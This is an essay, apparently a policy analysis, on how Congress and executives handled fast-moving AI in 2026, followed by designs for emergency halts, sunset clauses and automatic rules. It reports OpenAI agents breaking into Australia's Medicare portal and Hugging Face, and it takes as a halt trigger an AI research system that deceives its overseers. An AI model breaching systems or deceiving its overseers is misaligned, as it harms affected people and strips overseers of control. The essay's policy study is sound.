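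On 14 September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of House Democrats had asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the House recess, which was planned to start at the end of that week and last until early November. They wanted members to pass AI safeguards first, and argued that members might disagree about the details but not about the need to act. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress that could not find a consensus while Trump opposed regulation.

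On 29 September Johnson and Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a committee of each board review the findings. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

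Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also signed an executive order that day. Its headline change was to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

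The administration then took more than two months to agree the accord's first deadlines with the companies. On 3 December they set dates for four goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and the dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Scheuerman's doubts about how quickly the executive can act look justified here. Trump obtained the signatures in one afternoon, but agreeing the first deadlines for a fairly modest promise took longer than Congress needed to pass the bank rescue of 2008.

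No binding federal law on frontier AI appears to have followed by early December. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills, all still proposals.

### Who knew about the weaknesses in encryption?

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and most other private internet traffic. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the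 companies paused.

The public heard about this over one confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reconstruct in *The world is not ending*. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, though independent experts thought it impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the agency referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

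On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

It is unclear whether anyone told Congress before December. VandeHei describes months of private conversations between the administration and the companies but does not mention legislators. The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight may have heard about it in secret, since Cotton and Warner had received a briefing on Mythos in the spring. Other members had to rely on public announcements. A House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on the risks for 10 December, eight days after the NSA's warning. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, none from the NSA,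 Anthropic or OpenAI.

There was a good reason for some of this secrecy. Announcing in July that AI had found promising ways to attack encryption would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look before anyone had prepared a defence. Congress would probably have supported the request to pause the work, so secrecy may not have changed that decision. But if Congress had known in the summer, it could have started paying for hospitals and local governments to replace their old encryption months earlier, without needing the technical details.

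The same secrecy covered decisions about which models companies could release. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret system of regulation, although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. Hashim and colleagues likewise think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with an executive order that presents the reviews as voluntary. A legislator who read only the order would have badly underestimated how much power officials were using.

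### The breach that Australia learned about in September

Other governments had even less information. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

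In the encryption case, the American executive knew and Congress may not have. In Australia, neither ministers nor parliament knew, so neither could have responded, however quickly they were able to act. Some of the delay might have come from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done, which would be at least as worrying.

The damage was small this time, and Australia can still write rules for the next incident. But the case suggests that power in a fast takeoff would not simply move from legislatures to executives. Australia is a close American ally with capable security agencies, yet for about three months its government did not know that an American company's software had attacked its health system.

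### Cooperation, regulation and public opinion

The administration thinks working with AI companies is better than regulating them. The vice president made that case at the September meeting, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The main reason is that officials believe heavy rules would slow American companies and help China. The encryption case offers some further support, since companies told the government about an alarming discovery months before they told the public, and they might have been slower to report it if they had expected a penalty.

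But companies can refuse to cooperate voluntarily, as may have happened with the request to pause work on encryption. The government also resorted to an order in June, so companies had to guess whether officials would ask them to act or force them to. The five senators thought this uncertainty would harm American competitiveness. In their August letter, they argued that customers would switch to Chinese models if their access to American ones could end without notice. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the suspension in June.

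OpenAI's federal blueprint, also from June, called for a larger role for Congress, with mandatory testing of the most capable models and democratic control over the pace of development. Anthropic went further and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. It objected that the letter of 12 June had not followed such a process.

If Congress never acts on OpenAI's blueprint, the company will continue to set its own pace, even though it says someone else should. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian portal in the same month the company published the blueprint, which supports its proposal to make testing compulsory but weakens the case for letting it decide when to report incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than the blueprint, with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on systems far beyond human ability. People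 who share the White House's fear of falling behind China would object to compulsory testing at all.

Public opinion was closer to the critics than to the administration. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought the country should set safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). These answers do not amount to support for any particular law, since someone can want slower progress in general and still oppose a pause that might let China catch up. But they do show that voter satisfaction with the pace was not the reason Congress held back.

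### Why did Congress do so little?

Speed explains why Congress had no part in some individual decisions. Lutnick's letter took effect at once, and Congress, which took 13 days to pass the bank rescue in 2008, would have needed most of the 18 days that the talks lasted. But speed doesn't explain why there was still no law in December. Six months had passed since the June order, and committees had finished work on 11 bills. The recess planned for September and October was more than three times as long as the bank rescue had taken. Even if all companies had doubled their pace of progress, as METR measured at Anthropic, they would have done in six months what used to take about a year, which is uncomfortable for legislators but manageable.

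There is more evidence for partisan division. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Democrats wrote the August letter and asked to delay the recess. But the parties were not completely opposed. In September, Republican senator Todd Young pressed the White House for more oversight and warned about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). By December, one of the three main bills had a Republican sponsor. Most Republican voters in AP-NORC's poll also thought AI was moving too fast. The larger obstacle for Republican members was probably their own president's opposition to regulation.

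AI companies clearly had opportunities to lobby the government. Their heads met President Trump in person, and he said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. Two senators suspected that the industry had also influenced the unreleased framework. But there is little public evidence that lobbying stopped a particular bill, and the companies did not all want the same thing. OpenAI had asked for compulsory testing, and Anthropic had asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own products. Lobbying may have had more effect on the details of the June order than on Congress's failure to vote.

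Congress depended on the executive because it lacked expertise. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models properly, and Congress has nothing similar. A member who doubted the NSA's view of a model would have had trouble checking it. Yet legislators didn't need to test models to vote on whether companies should report incidents or hire auditors. In their August letter, the senators asked detailed and sensible questions about appeals, evidence and legal authority.

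The best explanation is that the president and the leaders of Congress chose not to regulate. Trump wanted voluntary rules and specified in his order that it did not authorise licensing. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor of the House, and none of the 11 bills had reached it by mid-September. Two weeks later, the Speaker attended the meeting where the companies agreed to police themselves. Members never had to vote on whether to regulate, so nobody knows whether a majority agreed with their leaders.

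Congress could move quickly on AI when its leaders wanted to. In the first week of December, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the suspected diversion of the company's chips to China, and senators were already discussing subpoenas for its board. It is much easier to hold a hearing about a scandal, where there is clearly a culprit to look for, than about an unreleased model.

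This choice could be legitimate. Voters elected a president who opposed regulation and a Congress whose leaders went along with him, and a legislature may reasonably decide that cooperation works better than law. But the takeoff argument describes a different problem, in which legislators want to act and can't do so in time. In 2026, time really was short for the June letter, but secrecy mattered more for encryption, and politics was the main reason there was no law.

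The next Congress will be a better test of whether legislatures can keep up, because Democrats take control in January 2027. If they pass a law within a few months while AI is progressing at least as fast as it did in 2026, speed can't have been the main obstacle that year. If Trump vetoes the law and either chamber falls short of the two-thirds needed to override him, the obstacle will again have been political. If Congress fails to pass a law even though both parties and the White House broadly agree, that would be much stronger evidence that legislatures can't keep up.

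### How much did the companies decide?

Officials could and did interrupt a release, but they depended on the companies for most of what they knew. A company told them about the gap in Anthropic's safeguards, and the developers told them about encryption. Companies also decided how to carry out what officials asked. Lutnick's letter was about foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to turn it into a worldwide shutdown.

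The companies had the most freedom over work inside their own laboratories. In August, for example, Anthropic's systems were doing far more of its research and development with only high-level human supervision than they had been in March. There is no public sign that any official approved this or that Congress debated it. The June order covered access to models before a company shared them with outsiders, and the September accord relied on each company's own controls and on auditors the company would hire.

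In 2026, therefore, the companies mostly decided whether to let automated AI research continue, which is the central decision in the takeoff argument. The executive branch could probably have stepped in if it had learned of a problem in time, since the June letter worked within hours. But the company would have had to report the problem first, and a company racing its competitors might not have hurried to do so.

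## Can a legislature authorise executive action in advance?

Through pre-authorisation, a legislature grants the executive a defined power before an emergency, which the executive may use if stated conditions are met. In an ordinary year, for example, Congress could settle what evidence would justify halting an AI project, and let officials act when that evidence appeared. Officials could then act as fast as the emergency required, because Congress would already have deliberated at its usual speed.

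Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance and activate their preparations as evidence emerges. For example, officials could work out with AI companies and data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. Legal safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that waited until very capable systems existed would start too late.

Without such a law, officials improvise. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic because he had no law written for the problem. Seven weeks later, senators were still asking how a company could challenge such an order, a question Congress could have settled in advance.

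### What the law would have to settle

A law that let the government stop the self-automating project for two weeks would need at least seven parts. Congress might fill them in like this:

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside testers find that a system doing most of its developer's research has probably deceived its overseers |
| Certification | The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and an independent inspector both sign the finding |
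| Permitted acts | The government may order the company to stop one named training run and keep its records |
| Forbidden acts | The government may not seize the model, use it or pass it to a competitor |
| Notice | Committee members from both parties get the full finding within 24 hours, and the public gets a summary within three days |
| Sunset | The order ends after 14 days unless Congress extends it, and officials may not issue another on the same evidence |
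| Court review | The company can ask a court to cancel the order, and the court must rule within five days |

Who certifies that the conditions for emergency action are met matters as much as the conditions themselves. If the president's own staff could do it, the conditions would not restrain the president. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic dealt with this problem. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who led the government, to appoint a dictator with emergency powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so consuls had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. A dictator served for at most six months, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none exceeded the six-month limit.

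Ackerman doesn't want to revive the Roman system, since it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis began. But a law on AI could keep the Roman rule that whoever declares an emergency doesn't gain power from it. The illustrative law also requires an inspector's signature because the head of the testing centre works for the Commerce Department and ultimately answers to the president.

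### Rising majorities

Ackerman was writing after the attacks of September 2001, and he mainly had in mind the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. He thought terrorists could kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the American government. He therefore saw the constitutional danger as a frightened country making its government "too strong in the long run".

He proposed letting the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet. The emergency would then end unless legislators renewed it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. The last column assumes AI is advancing ten times as fast as today and shows how long the progress made in each stage would take at today's rate.

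| Who must approve | How long the power lasts | AI progress at a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| The executive alone | 1 week, or 2 if the legislature is not sitting | 70 to 140 days |
| A simple majority | 2 to 3 months | 20 to 30 months |
| 60% | 2 months | 20 months |
| 70% | 2 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 2 months at a time | 20 months each time |

Regular votes would force politicians and the press to ask again whether the emergency was necessary. As the threshold for renewal rose, smaller and smaller minorities could block it, so the governing party would find it harder to campaign as the nation's saviour. A president who knew that he would soon need 70% of the votes would also use the power more carefully.

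Ackerman expected the arrangement to let nervous legislators vote for the emergency in the first panic, when it would pass anyway, and vote against it later without looking weak on terrorism. He checked whether Congress had enough members likely to vote against it. In the Congress that sat during the attacks, 115 of the 435 House members had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80% of the issues it scored. That would be enough to deny the emergency an 80% majority.

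France has tried something close to the first two stages. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the president declared a state of emergency, which only parliament could extend beyond 12 days. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years. Requiring larger majorities might not have ended it much sooner. In July 2016, after an attack in Nice, the National Assembly voted for an extension by 489 to 26, or about 95%. Ackerman concedes that repeated, devastating attacks could sustain such majorities, and a series of AI disasters might do the same.

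Rising majorities also give the executive a reason to hide its mistakes, because it could lose the next vote if bad news came out. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes giving the political minority control over information about the emergency. For the self-automating project, the opposition would need to see the deception tests and be able to show them to its own experts. A briefing for party leaders who couldn't discuss it with anyone would not be enough.

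### Fourteen days without a training run

Suppose both officials sign the finding on the self-automating project, and the company stops its training run that afternoon. Congress then has 14 days, one more than it took to pass the 2008 bank rescue. In that time, outside testers can repeat the deception tests, and committees can question the researchers who disagree about them.

At a tenfold pace, 14 days of research would bring as much progress as 140 days at today's rate. Without the halt, Congress would be voting on a system 140 days more advanced than the one in the finding. The halt prevents that, provided the company does not move the work elsewhere. But a rival working at the tenfold pace would still make 140 days of progress in those two weeks, and a project with a two-month lead would lose nearly a quarter of that lead.

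Ackerman's later stages are too long for a fast takeoff. The first vote requiring an 80% majority would come more than six months after the emergency began, and by then AI could have made more progress than it would in five years at today's rate. Congress could shorten each stage to two weeks, but it would then have to debate the same halt almost continuously.

A more basic problem is that when a halt on AI research lapses, the research restarts. It makes sense for a minority to be able to end an emergency detention power, because people then get their normal liberties back. But if a halt on AI research had reached the 80% stage, just over a fifth of one chamber could restart a project that most legislators still thought dangerous.

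Congress could therefore require only a simple majority to extend a halt, but a larger majority each time it renews powers to use AI, such as for automated surveillance or cyberattacks. This might make it too easy to stop useful research, but legislators could debate that years in advance, before they knew which company or party would benefit.

### How the 2001 authorisation grew

The authorisation for the use of military force that Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 2001 is the best-known example of the danger of loose wording. The Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. It let the president use all necessary and appropriate force against any nation, organisation or person that he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. This left the president to decide who was covered, and the law had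 no expiry date, geographical limit or list of forbidden acts.

Members were thinking mainly of al-Qaeda and its hosts in Afghanistan, the Taliban. Later administrations extended the law to groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight, which they called "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the law. These groups included an al-Qaeda branch in Yemen that formed in 2009 and al-Shabaab, a Somali group that became a serious force about five years after the vote.

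In 2014 the Obama administration applied the law to the Islamic State because the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although al-Qaeda had publicly disowned it a few months earlier. By the end of 2016 the United States was relying on the law for military action in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Rozenshtein notes that the law was still in effect two decades after the attacks.

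The administration's lawyers reasonably argued that an armed group shouldn't escape the law by splitting or changing its name. But each step relied on the one before, and Congress did not have to vote on any. Barbara Lee, the only member to vote against the authorisation, had warned that it was a blank cheque with no time limit.

In 2015 President Obama asked Congress for a new authorisation to use force against the Islamic State that would expire after three years. Congress never voted on it. The old law already let the war continue, so members could avoid a vote that might later embarrass them.

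Officials could extend a law against "dangerous AI training" in much the same way. They might first apply it to fine-tuning existing models, then to companies that supplied the computers, and then to researchers who published similar methods. A sunset clause would force Congress to decide whether it agreed with these extensions, though it would not prevent the first of them.

### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

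Congress tried to keep emergencies from continuing indefinitely by passing the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares an emergency under the act can use powers in many other laws, but has to name the ones he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency at any time by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

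The Supreme Court took away this kind of check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa. Immigration officials let him stay, and the House voted to overrule them. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. The ruling also cast doubt on votes by both chambers that bypassed the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the emergencies act to require that a resolution ending an emergency be subject to the president's veto.

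Congress now usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes, so 34 senators can keep one going. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Weitzman (2021) cites national polls in which most Americans disapproved, one of them by 55% to 37%. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him.

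Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later. Annual expiry has done little to end emergencies, because the president decides whether to renew them. An emergency that President Carter declared in 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

Congressional leaders can also remove a check that the law provides. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote on ending an emergency within a set number of days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies behind some of Trump's new tariffs. The rule spared Republican members a vote that might have divided them.

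Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 by treating trade imbalances as a national security emergency, as Rozenshtein points out. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act did not allow tariffs, after importers had been paying them for about a year.

After *Chadha*, Congress can't keep the right to end a power without the president, but it can do well by granting a power that expires by itself. A 14-day order would end without a vote. Extending it would take a new law, which a president who wanted the extension would sign. Opponents could block the extension by defeating it in one chamber, whereas opponents of the border emergency needed two-thirds of both chambers to end it.

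Ackerman's higher thresholds would be hard to adopt in the United States. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal a 70% requirement with the president's agreement. Making the requirement permanent would take a constitutional amendment, which is unlikely to pass in time.

### The 60-day clock and the war with Iran

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 ends a power automatically, at least on paper. A president who starts military action without approval must notify Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees to more time, according to CBS News. The president can seek another 30 days if troops need it to withdraw safely, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). The law also lets both chambers order an earlier withdrawal without the president's signature, but *Chadha* put the validity of that kind of vote in doubt.

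Presidents had found ways around the limit before. In 2011 American forces were still bombing Libya after 60 days, and the Obama administration argued that their limited role did not amount to "hostilities".

The 2026 war with Iran was a much harder test of the law. American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the requirement was constitutional.

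Trump's letter acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February, which Lawfare points out would clearly start the War Powers Resolution's clock. The argument was therefore about whether a ceasefire had stopped it. The lawyer Tess Bridgeman saw the clock as only a fallback, and argued in a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* that Trump should have asked Congress before the first strike.

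Congress did eventually object. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 50 to 47 on 19 May to move a withdrawal resolution out of committee, and that House leaders postponed a vote on a similar one the next day. The House passed its resolution on 3 June. The Senate agreed by 50 votes to 48 on 23 June, 115 days after the war began, with four Republicans in favour (States Newsroom, *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war*, 2026).

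Common Dreams reports that in 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the Senate failed to override him. The June resolution did not need his signature. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) describes the June resolution as the first successful use of that procedure. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

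Two weeks later, on 7 July, American strikes resumed. Roll Call reported that the administration's notice to Congress called them "defensive" and "limited" but suggested open-ended operations. Jewish Insider's *Democrats denounce Trump’s return to Iran war* (2026) explains that the notice implied a new conflict, with a new 60-day period. On that reading, a president could fight for years by pausing every two months. Critics, as summarised by Common Dreams, say the count starts with the first strike and continues until military action ends.

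On 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 for a second resolution to halt military action in Iran, but the Senate rejected a similar one by 49 votes to 47 (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another by 50 votes to 49 on 24 September (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026).

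The clock failed mainly because the president decided whether it was running, and nothing happened when it ran out. Slowness mattered less, since Congress had two months to act before the deadline and the war was public. Most Republicans in both chambers also supported the president, so many members did not want to use the power the law was meant to protect. Anderson argues that such resolutions can have legal effects even if they lack the force of law. For example, a judge might treat them as evidence that Congress opposes a war, although American courts have usually avoided ruling on ongoing wars.

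A limit on an AI halt would be easier to enforce than a limit on war. After 14 days, the company could restart its training run and challenge any attempt to stop it, as the steel companies challenged President Truman. No one was in a similar position to resist the war with Iran. A power to use AI in cyberattacks would be much more like the war, because the president would give the orders and soldiers or machines would carry them out. Congress could still write the sunset more carefully, for instance by counting every operation against the same country within a year as one conflict.

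### How broad should the power be?

The illustrative law covers one named training run. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they did so during a test. It also would not have covered the mathematical work that threatened encryption, and it might not apply to a company that improved a finished model without a new training run. Legislators can only list the dangers they have thought of, and a fast takeoff would probably produce others.

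Congress could instead let the president take any measures necessary to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. That would cover all these cases, but it would leave the president to decide whether a deceptive system or losing to China was the greater harm, which is the question Congress was supposed to debate. A president could use the same authority to halt the self-automating project or to give it more computers.

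Congress could reduce the problem by making a power broad only where a mistake would be easy to reverse. For example, it could allow a 14-day halt for any serious danger, including one that nobody had foreseen, but require a new vote before the government seized a model or used it. A short sunset suits a broad trigger because officials can respond to a surprise at once and Congress can judge their response two weeks later. The deadline helps little if officials can do something irreversible in those two weeks, so the list of permitted acts matters more.

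Canada provides some evidence that a legislature can authorise executive action in advance. Its parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988, partly because an earlier government had used a much broader law against separatists in Quebec. No government used the new act until 14 February 2022, when lorry drivers were blocking central Ottawa. The House of Commons approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151 a week later, and the government ended it two days after that. The act also required a public inquiry, which found that the government had met the legal test. A federal judge disagreed in January 2024. The blockades were a far simpler problem than a fast takeoff, but the government acted quickly, had to win a vote within days and had to explain itself afterwards.

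South Africa has come closer to Ackerman's scheme. Its constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days, allows a first extension by simple majority and requires a 60% vote for any later one. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister extend it every month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted more than two years. Limiting one power achieves little if officials can use a less restricted one instead, so an American law on AI would also have to rule out using export controls or the Defense Production Act for the same purpose.

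Some critics would prefer no emergency power. As Ackerman summarises their worry, once a special procedure exists, officials will use it for middling problems that ordinary law could handle. The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggested that officials who have to break the law in a real emergency should do so openly and let the public judge them afterwards, so that judges don't stretch the law to excuse them. Ackerman replied that officials who treated lawbreaking as a virtue might stir up more panic to stay in power. After a fast takeoff, the public might also be unable to judge what officials had done.

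Whether the critics are right depends partly on what officials would do without the power. In June 2026, officials acted without waiting for Congress. A new law would have given Anthropic a deadline, a list of reasons and access to a court, none of which was guaranteed during the 18 days of private talks after Lutnick's letter. The risk of overuse matters more if officials would otherwise do nothing.

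### Who might misuse it?

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a poorly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except one that it favoured. A president could cite a real danger to justify this. If several leading companies had systems that sometimes deceived their overseers, officials could test one company's systems thoroughly and leave its competitor alone. During a fast takeoff, a 14-day halt at the first company would give the competitor 140 days' worth of progress at today's rate, and a second halt might put the first company permanently behind.

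Competitors could also try to trigger the power. Another American company had warned senior officials about the gap in Anthropic's safeguards before the letter of June 2026. The warning may have been sincere, and governments need companies to report dangers. But a company that could get its rival shut down for two weeks would have a strong reason to look for faults in the rival's models.

IFP recommends that any policy on automated research avoid creating an apparatus that is likely to be misused, and avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. The second condition is hard to satisfy because a company that tests its own systems for deception and reports the results would reach the trigger first, while a careless one would have nothing to report. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the same outside tests for every company above a certain size, and requiring officials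 to publish their reasons when they halt one company but not another with similar results.

Ackerman wanted the government to fully compensate innocent people it had detained. Congress could likewise compensate a company if later tests showed that a halt had been a mistake. Officials would then have a reason to check the evidence, and companies would have less reason to hide it. But compensating a company for two idle weeks in the largest data centres would be very expensive, which could make officials too cautious.

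None of these safeguards would help if the president chose not to act. Pre-authorisation only permits the executive to halt the self-automating project. A president who worried more about China than about the results of the deception tests could leave the 14-day power unused, and the research would continue without a vote.

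## Can standing rules do the work of decisions?

A standing rule applies without a new decision once certain conditions hold, so it doesn't depend on the president wanting to act. The 14-day halt in the illustrative law is a power rather than a rule, because officials may stop the self-automating project's training run but don't have to. Written as a standing rule, the law would require the company to stop the run within hours of the testers' finding. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the research would stop even if no official acted, as it would under the rule but not under the power.

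A standing rule has to be more precise than a power given to officials, because nobody will be there to settle what it leaves unclear. Officials can argue about what "serious danger" means, but a rule needs a number or an event that someone can check. American stock exchanges and US hazardous-waste law have relied on such rules for decades.

### Fifteen minutes without trading

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. A presidential commission recommended automatic pauses, and the exchanges introduced them a year later. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, explain the appeal: people write the stop while they are calm, so nobody has to decide on it when they aren't. The current version works like this:

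1. The exchanges take the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.
2. They compare it with the index's value throughout the day.
3. If the index has fallen 7%, every exchange stops trading shares for 15 minutes.
4. If it reopens and the fall reaches 13%, they stop for another 15 minutes.
5. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day.

The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. No exchange can stay open to take its competitors' customers.

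Regulators took 25 years to get the thresholds right. The original rule used points on another index, the Dow Jones, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls were enough to trigger it. On 27 October 1997, a drop of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices then fell so fast that they reached the next threshold and closed the market 24 minutes after it reopened. Shares recovered much of the loss the next day. Regulators switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%, which proved too high in May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and mostly recovered the same afternoon. A separate rule on the Chicago futures exchange did work that day, pausing trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices began to rise.

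Regulators then chose the present thresholds, and in March 2020 the 7% rule halted trading four times in ten days. Trading resumed on schedule each time, and prices never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and investment firms judged that the halts had worked as intended. But nobody can know what would have happened without them, and on one of those days the index still closed down 12%.

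China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Investors who saw prices nearing a threshold apparently hurried to sell before the market closed, pushing prices towards it. The rule shut the market on its first day. Three days later it shut the market again after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the rule. An AI company close to a threshold might similarly rush to finish a training run.

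A stock index is also much easier to measure than anything in AI research, because it is calculated from millions of public trades and nobody has to ask a company for it.

### A ban that started if the regulator was late

Agencies often miss the deadlines Congress sets for them. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in 1985 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. A company that opposes a planned regulation benefits from every month of delay.

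Congress reversed that incentive in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous-waste law:

1. The law banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground, with a separate starting date for each group of wastes between 1986 and 1990.
2. The EPA could replace the ban on a waste with a treatment standard. Companies that met the standard could bury what was left.
3. If the EPA missed its deadlines in 1988 or 1989, companies could use landfills only at better-built sites, and only after certifying that they had no practical way to treat the waste.
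4. If it had still not set a standard by 8 May 1990, the ban on that waste became total.

Lawyers call provisions like these "hammers". Chemical companies that would once have welcomed delay now needed the EPA to finish on time, because otherwise they would have nowhere to put their waste.

The EPA signed the last set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline, so the total ban never took effect for the remaining wastes. It had missed some earlier deadlines, and the weaker restrictions then applied as Congress had planned. The tight schedule caused problems. The EPA gave many wastes extra time because the country lacked plants to treat them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the final rule for letting companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly. The same law also set an automatic penalty for companies. Landfills and similar sites lost permission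 to operate if they did not certify by November 1985 that they were monitoring groundwater and could pay for any damage, and roughly two-thirds of them lost it.

The threat of a harsh default does not always make people act. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts to push a committee of its own members to agree on savings. The committee failed, the cuts began in March 2013, and Congress later loosened them several times.

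The effect of a standing rule depends on what happens when nobody makes a decision. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, but it can start testing one on people 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects. Automated AI research continues by default. Kornbluh wants an AI law with deadlines and automatic defaults, modelled on the hazardous waste law. For example, Congress could give an agency six months to set standards for AI systems that do most of their developer's research, and bar companies from starting to use new systems that way if the agency misses the deadline. The self-automating project's owners would then have a strong reason to help the agency finish.

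### What the companies promised

AI developers wrote standing rules for themselves before any legislature did. Many of these rules are if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model reaches a certain ability, the company will add certain safeguards before going further. Anthropic published the first well-known set of these commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

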